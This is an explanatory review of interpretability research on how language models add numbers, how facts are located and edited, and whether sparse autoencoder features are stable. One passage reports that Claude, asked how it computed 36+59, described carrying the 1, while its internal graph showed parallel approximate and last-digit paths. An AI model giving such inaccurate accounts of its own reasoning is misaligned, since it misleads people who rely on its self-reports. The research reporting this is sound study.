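Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally had a smaller effect on other prompts. We would expect a partial drop if several rules support each answer. The researchers then ablated, for each prompt, neurons whose rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer this way was enough to bring accuracy close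 to zero.

The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more applicable neurons on average, and those neurons supported the right answer only slightly less. Someone with the full list of rules would therefore struggle to predict which sums the model gets wrong.

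The four operations share three attention heads, but the sets of important neurons for any two operations overlap by only 0.54 on average. The small networks began to generalise long after memorising their training sums, whereas the final rules in Pythia-6.9B accumulated gradually. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these rules replaced an earlier mechanism.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number a by nine coordinates, which are a itself and

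cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle make a helix, and this helix has four circles. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in GPT-J's activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 partly because people count in tens, so the choice of periods reflects a human convention as well as the model's activity.

To add 36 and 59, the model would add their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95. That circle alone barely separates 95 from 94 and 96, but the circle with period 2 separates them easily because 95 is odd and the other two are even. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle,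 and only their positions on the line differ.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in activity for a different first number and measured how much this raised the logit of the new sum. They then repeated the experiment, replacing the real activity with the nearest point on a helix fitted separately for each of six tasks. As a baseline, they used the nine directions along which the activity varies most. The table gives each substitute's largest effect as a share of the real activity's largest effect.

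| Task | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 102% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix beats the baseline on addition, subtraction and remainders but not on the other three tasks, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The helix may not extend to larger numbers either. GPT-J's activity along its main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

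Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition in GPT-J through three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later blocks convert it into logits. With 1% of its neurons active and the rest set to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the test prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted lines and waves kept about three quarters of that performance, which would be roughly 60% of the prompts.

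Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the helix for a + b as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm. But Pizza also produces a point for the sum, and they could not find the multiplication that distinguishes Clock. They also say they do not know how the MLP blocks build the new helix. Their evidence therefore supports some kind of rotation but doesn't show that it is Clock's. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is because each of Llama's neurons multiplies two sums, which neurons in the other two models can't do.

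### An approximate sum and a last digit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, followed the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affect which others on a single prompt. (A later section explains how researchers build these.)

The graph shows several parallel paths. On one, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. On another, features for "about 36 plus about 60" activate features for sums near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

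The model has features like "6 plus 9", which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, because a feature can't detect a sum in one step. A feature adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those totals use the same four contributions. So no feature can respond to every sum of 5 and nothing else unless an earlier layer has already combined the numbers. Adding angles was the difficult step in the small networks for much the same reason.

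To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features. Reversing "ends in 6" made the model confidently answer 98. The approximate path had kept the tens digit, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments are stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any particular rule for combining them.

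In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the method taught at school, including carrying the 1, although the graph for the longer prompt contained the same features as before.

They also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text that contains no written sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict the end. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they swapped the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as one would expect if the model uses the same lookup table for dates. This is good evidence that one step of the explanation holds beyond the prompt where the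 researchers found it. Lindsey and colleagues leave for future work how the model works out that it needs to add, and what to add.

### Are these three mechanisms or one?

The accounts overlap despite their different names. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b responds most to sums with a certain last digit, so it fits one of the rules Nikankin and colleagues describe. A neuron that follows a wave of period 100 roughly matches a rule for a range of sums, but its response changes gradually at the edges of the range. McCracken and colleagues made a similar point about small networks, where neurons that compute waves also pick out approximate cosets. In Claude, the last-digit path may play the same role as the circle with period 10, and the approximate path the same role as the line and the circle with the longest period. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree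 with the bag of heuristics.

One conflict is over which patterns the neurons follow. Nikankin and colleagues' rules include remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, which Kantamneni and Tegmark's waves, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, cannot produce. Neurons that follow these remainder rules could account for some of the performance that the fitted waves lose. But the rules cover all four operations, so these neurons may matter mostly for multiplication or division. Both groups studied GPT-J, so checking the same neurons against both descriptions could settle this.

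The three accounts also differ on whether the model has an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules. In the other two accounts, the model works in stages, with one layer computing something about the sum that later layers use. The argument about features for sums of 5 favours stages, at least for ordinary neurons. Nikankin and colleagues partly allow for stages, since they found neurons that respond to a single number and seem to prepare information for later layers.

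GPT-J does not have an algorithm for addition, if "algorithm" means a procedure that works for any two numbers. It got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, which used numbers up to 99, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark included instructions, which helped considerably. Both groups ran their patching experiments on sums the model got right, so neither account covers most of what GPT-J does with larger numbers.

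### Longer sums

Sun tested whether a model uses the same circuit for sums of different lengths. He argues that a model that learned a separate circuit for each length would eventually run out of capacity and fail on longer sums. He gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, he scored the model's roughly 79,000 connections with an attribution method and ranked them. He compared every pair of rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Sun calls a model's circuit stable if these correlations are high on average. Because he compares full rankings, he doesn't need to choose a cut-off for which connections belong to the circuit.

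He does need a cut-off for calling two circuits equivalent. At 0.6, the 64 circuits fell into about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

At 0.4 they were all one family, so the model seems to use some connections for every sum. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79.

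The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, but the model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes the separate families as a sign that the model has not fully learned that a + b equals b + a. The accuracy figures show this without any circuit analysis, though the families suggest where else to look for sudden drops in accuracy.

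Within a family, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. For sums of two equally long numbers, and for sums with a one-digit second number, Sun fitted a curve based on the idea that a longer sum repeats one-digit additions and accumulates their errors. The curve explained over 99% of the variance, but it has three adjustable constants and each family has only eight lengths, so it would fit almost any smooth decline well. Sun also fitted it to accuracies he had already measured. Fitting it to sums of up to five digits and predicting accuracy on longer ones would better test whether stability can forecast failure.

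Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. Gemma 2 models split numbers into single-digit tokens, so changing a number's length also changes how many tokens the model must combine. The families might differ in how the model aligns the digits rather than in how it adds them.

### Sums in words

A model that can add 44 and 22 can't necessarily add "forty-four plus twenty-two". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on additions and subtractions written in digits and in words in three languages. They defined a circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. Because the models often got the problems written in words wrong, they scored each neuron by its effect on the answer the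 model actually gave.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other. That is far more than the roughly 1% expected by chance, but most of the neurons still differ.

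The digit circuit also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right. The model nearly always failed when the circuit's neurons contributed little, and succeeded more often, though far from always, when they contributed a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, the size of their contribution accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness on English sums, about as much as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.9%). Uncertainty predicted correctness better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and in Italian. De Varda and colleagues don't link the neurons to any algorithm and say they can't yet explain why the prediction works.

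*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in three sizes of Llama model, the circuit shared between symbolic sums, code and word problems is both necessary and sufficient for arithmetic. This finding is more favourable to sharing than the earlier evidence, but the two are compatible if the shared neurons matter most. Tests on three Llama models provide little evidence about other model families.

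### Comparing numbers in different families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, compares models from different families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on the simpler task of deciding which of two numbers is larger. In the Qwen models, the circuit had much the same structure at every size, and a few attention heads wrote the signal that the answer depends on. In the other families, this information appeared much earlier in the network and was spread over many components.

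Here, two model families have "the same circuit" if the signal appears at a similar stage and a similarly small group of heads writes it. In Trott's terms, this is partly a functional match and partly a positional one. Two families could differ in both respects and still compare numbers by the same procedure, such as digit by digit from the left. But the result does show that a circuit found in Qwen may not exist in the same form in other families.

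The difference might come from the design of the attention heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three types of circuit in Pythia and Qwen2.5 and found them far more concentrated and stable in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, and Venkatesh concludes that this design matters more than size. But the two model families also differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

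Tokenization is a particular problem for arithmetic. Rai and colleagues ran their addition experiments only on Llama because it reads most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not. A model that receives 482 in pieces has to combine them before it can compute the number's size, so the relevant signal could appear later and depend more on attention heads. The models used in the helix and bag-of-heuristics studies all read such numbers as single tokens, at least up to a few hundred. Both groups warn that models that read one digit at a time may add differently.

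## Factual recall: why locating a fact does not show how to change it

A model can't work out from the words "Space Needle" that the tower is in Seattle, as it can work out a sum from its digits, so its weights must somehow hold that fact. If researchers could find those weights, they should be able to correct the fact there, and success would seem to confirm that they had found the right place. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) followed this reasoning, and its editing method works, but it works almost as well in layers where the paper's tracing method finds little sign of the fact.

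### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the first, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activity. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore the saved activity at one token and one layer, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. They do this for every token and layer.

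Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

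To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats W, the matrix through which an MLP block's neurons write their output, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the neurons' average activity when the model reads "Space Needle" in various contexts. The value v is an output, found by optimisation, that makes the model answer "Paris" instead. ROME then replaces W with

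W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C describes which keys typically occur in ordinary text, and Λ is the gap between v and the old output Wk, scaled so that W′k = v. Among all the changes that achieve this, ROME picks the one that disturbs other memories least.

On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6%, so this score alone is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to a harder test, in which ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without changing other facts. Rival methods achieved only one of these two results.

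### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and then used ROME to edit it at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. Tracing located many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

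For each fact and layer, they recorded two numbers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore the MLP output at that layer and its neighbours, five layers in all. The rewrite score measures how far the edit raises the probability p of the new, false answer:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9. If a fact is easiest to change where tracing finds it, the two numbers should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the rewrite score from each factor:

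| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer alone explains 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raises this by 0.1 points. This result alone is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the low scores at the last layer.

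But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit has to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

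Both sets of results can be right, because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where a model's activity carries a fact during one run. Editing requires a place where a change can alter the answer, and there may be many such places, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. A strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Hase and colleagues offer a related hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they find it surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

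The hypothesis is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture about the middle layers. If it is true, a successful edit to a layer is not evidence that the layer held the fact beforehand. This affects more than ROME, because many studies had confirmed a location by intervening there and seeing the behaviour change. Tracing was still useful for choosing a *token*, because ROME works better at the end of the subject's name than elsewhere.

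### When later layers make up the loss

Researchers can also look for a fact by ablating parts of the model and seeing what it can no longer recall. But other parts may compensate, as the backup name movers did in the indirect-object task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model recalling facts.

They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's answer, and its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also removes its output from the input to later layers. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks,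 which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose a layer directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball". If the rest of the model repairs 70% of the loss when that layer is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.6. Another layer that adds 1.0, with no repair when it is ablated, would look more important, although it normally contributes half as much.

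How misleading the 0.6 is depends on the kind of repair. If another layer has taken over, 0.6 understates what the first layer normally contributes. But if a later MLP block was already cancelling 1.4 of the 2.0, 0.6 is also the layer's net contribution in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some of this self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

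Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling, not from backups. Before computing the logits, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. If the right answer's logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 9.5. If rescaling then enlarges that by 2%, the logit ends at 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect, though they treat the figure as rough.

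They think partial repair does limited harm to circuit research. A search only has to decide whether a part belongs in the circuit, and the few parts that matter most usually stand out even when repair greatly reduces their measured effect. Borderline parts may be misclassified, and repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts. An explanation of how the repair works may not generalise well either. For one head in Pythia-160M, the neuron most often among the top ten repairing neurons ranked there on only 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

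### How patching can wake an unused pathway

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, and patching can make one look more important than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how the second error happens when researchers patch a single direction in a component's activity instead of the whole component.

Suppose a component's activity has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0, so the component does nothing for this task. Prompt A gives (−1, 0) and prompt B gives (1, 0). A researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal (1, 1), moving B's point parallel to the diagonal until its projection onto the diagonal matches A's. This moves B's point to (0, −1), where the second coordinate is no longer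 0, so the patch changes the output.

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, and neither does patching both, which gives A's activity. Yet the diagonal patch makes it look as though the diagonal carries the information that distinguishes A from B.

MLP blocks have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activity can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues tested the layer 8 block on the indirect-object task, where it plays no significant part according to Wang and colleagues. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block slightly increased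 it. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't use, the cut shrank to 13.5%.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with cuts of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. A cut above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. The MLP block still contained an effective direction after its weights were replaced with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

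Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along certain directions in MLP blocks switched the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction that the rest of the model can't use, or when they patched the whole block.

A ROME edit adds a fixed vector to a block's output, in proportion to how far the block's activity points in a certain direction, and patching a direction changes the output in nearly the same way. For each of a set of ROME edits, the researchers built a closely related intervention on one direction, and in layers 20 to 35 the two had very similar effects. When they removed the unusable part of the direction, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a pathway through a block that stored nothing about the fact, which would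 explain why ROME works at nearly every layer.

Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is meant to change the model. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the fact was in that block. They also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change other facts that follow from it.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that a model's activity nearly always varies in ways that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction will usually have an unusable part. Their group includes the developers of the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train their directions.

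They make the point with a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third value as what really carries the signal and the diagonal between the first two as the illusion. Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5), and patching the diagonal gives (3, 2, 1). Both produce an output of 5.

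Wu and colleagues then apply the check for illusions to the third value. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remaining direction moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so by this check the real carrier is an illusion too.

The 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remaining direction, though. That direction is shorter than the original, and Makelov and colleagues' method rescales it to length 1 before patching. The patch then gives about (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so rescaling improves the result, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the result worse. The diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in this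 example, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two roles. They argue that in a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix activity from different components.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but it made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had answered that several components share this signal, so three such contributions would be enough to change the model's choice.

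For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and would probably not work for any other. This is a serious objection to treating such a direction as an explanation of how the model recalls facts. It weakens the argument about ROME less, because ROME also fits each edit to one fact.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in the MLP blocks and concluded that these carry hardly any information about the order of the names. They propose training a direction on many examples and testing it on new ones. Makelov and colleagues had already done that for names, and their MLP direction still had its effect on new names and sentence templates. Such a transfer test is necessary, but it would not have revealed the unused pathway.

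### Can a better location make an edit last?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that Hase and colleagues' result applies to one way of locating facts, causal tracing. This method ranks components by their effect on the output, which Guo and colleagues think favours components that retrieve an answer and put it in the required form. Editing those components leaves the fact in the model, so a differently worded question can still elicit it. Guo and colleagues instead edit the earlier MLP blocks that look up the fact.

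They tested this in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. To find the lookup blocks, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from each layer's activity, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those blocks to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in parts of the model chosen by causal tracing.

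When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup blocks gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models with edited lookup blocks.

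The retraining result rests on this one task. In the others, the facts came back too easily or not at all, wherever the edit had been made. Still, the result is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding. Editing nearly any layer can make a model give a new answer to a familiar prompt, so location makes little difference to that. It may matter more for whether the old answer remains in the model.

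All such comparisons are limited because nobody knows where a model really stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training facts into known places. They trained models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups.

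The methods suppressed the answers but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple unlearning method to the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted those attacks. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that location matters, but suggests that current methods are poor at finding the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues which, like Hase and colleagues, found that successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights chosen by localisation methods.

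The planted facts are an unusually easy case because the details to be forgotten and those to be kept went into separate weights. In an ordinary model, facts may share weights, so removing one could damage others even if researchers had located it well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT have substantial side effects on a model's general abilities, and that newer methods have largely reduced these effects by drawing on findings about how a model's activity represents knowledge.

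*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) uses proofs instead of tests to show that disabling a circuit removes one skill and preserves another. The proofs cover networks ranging from toy examples to a standard transformer, and they hold for every input in a continuous region, including inputs nobody has tested. They apply only to the edited weights, which retraining would change, so a network could still relearn the removed skill.

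## Sparse autoencoder features: stability across seeds and tests against random networks

Editing a fact or ablating a circuit often has side effects because the same parts of a model serve several purposes. Even a single neuron can serve more than one purpose. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, so listing it in a circuit doesn't tell the reader which of the two matters. In 2023 Anthropic called uninterpretable neurons a serious roadblock to understanding language models and proposed studying features instead, which a second network extracts from the model's activity. It also reported that these features were "largely universal between different models", so lessons from one model might carry over to others.

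### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of them are present at once. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts as three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Each neuron responds to at least two of the concepts, but when only one concept is present, the direction of the layer's activity still identifies it.

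A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. It takes the activity h at one place in the model, turns it into a much longer list of feature activities f, and rebuilds h from that list. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest form:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

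‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity ĥ. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, weighted by the constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose λ is 0.01, and the SAE can rebuild h either with an error of 0.5 and a total feature activity of 10, or with an error of 0.1 and a total of 80. The losses are 0.6 and 0.9, so training favours the first option, which is less accurate but has lower feature activity. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest feature activities, setting the rest to zero (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2025).

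Nothing in this loss requires a feature to be understandable, or to be something the model itself uses. Researchers have to test both separately.

### Two runs on the same model

If a model had one true set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed.

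To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose first had to match up the features, because the numbering is arbitrary and feature 12 in one SAE might correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the rebuilt activity. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

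Two SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP block in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were compared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

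Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts would activate the feature. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that a person would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for instance, that it will never lie. The missing features are a problem for that hope, because the model may still represent a concept that one SAE's list omits.

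The 30% figure depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Agreement fell as the researchers added features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of that kind on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. One-to-one matching may also make two SAEs look more different than they are. If one has a single feature for punctuation and the other has separate features for commas and full stops, the punctuation feature can match at most one of them, although both SAEs capture much the same information. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, and doubt that they are a universal list. On that view, disagreement between seeds is less worrying, but a feature's presence in one SAE is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit.

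A much smaller dictionary gave the opposite result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted to sort the sentences a model writes while reasoning into a few types, such as checking an earlier result. They trained an SAE with only 15 features on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's average activity in each sentence. They repeated this with five seeds and used Paulo and Belrose's matching method. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886.

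This fits the trend that Paulo and Belrose found, though the two studies also differ in model, data and the use of whole sentences, so size may not explain the entire gap. With room for only 15 features, an SAE has to use the directions that account for the most variation, and different seeds are likely to find the same ones. With 131,000, there are many almost equally good ways to divide up the detail, and the result can depend on the seed. The coarse features are therefore the reproducible ones, but much of the reason for moving from neurons to SAE features was to capture the detail. A stable feature also may not change the model's behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues assumed that their 15 might not, because SAEs are trained to find directions that explain variation, so they trained a separate set of vectors to steer the model.

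### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have another language model interpret them. It reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature activates on new texts, and the feature scores well if those predictions are right. A high score is supposed to show that the SAE has found something meaningful in the network.

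Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs on networks that had nothing meaningful to find. They used three versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers but kept the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input). In the second, they randomised the embeddings too. The third was the model before training. They trained TopK SAEs on each version and scored 100 features from each SAE.

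In many cases, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was narrow in the largest models and wider in the smallest. Scores fell close to chance only in a control, a trained model that received a new random vector for each token, even when a token was repeated.

The high scores in random networks may come from features that respond to a single word, which are easy to describe. A random network gives the word "small" the same input vector each time, so later layers still carry information about which word it was, and an SAE can pick that up. In one randomised network, a feature responded to the token "Stark" in the unrelated names "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" (a company) and "Tony Stark".

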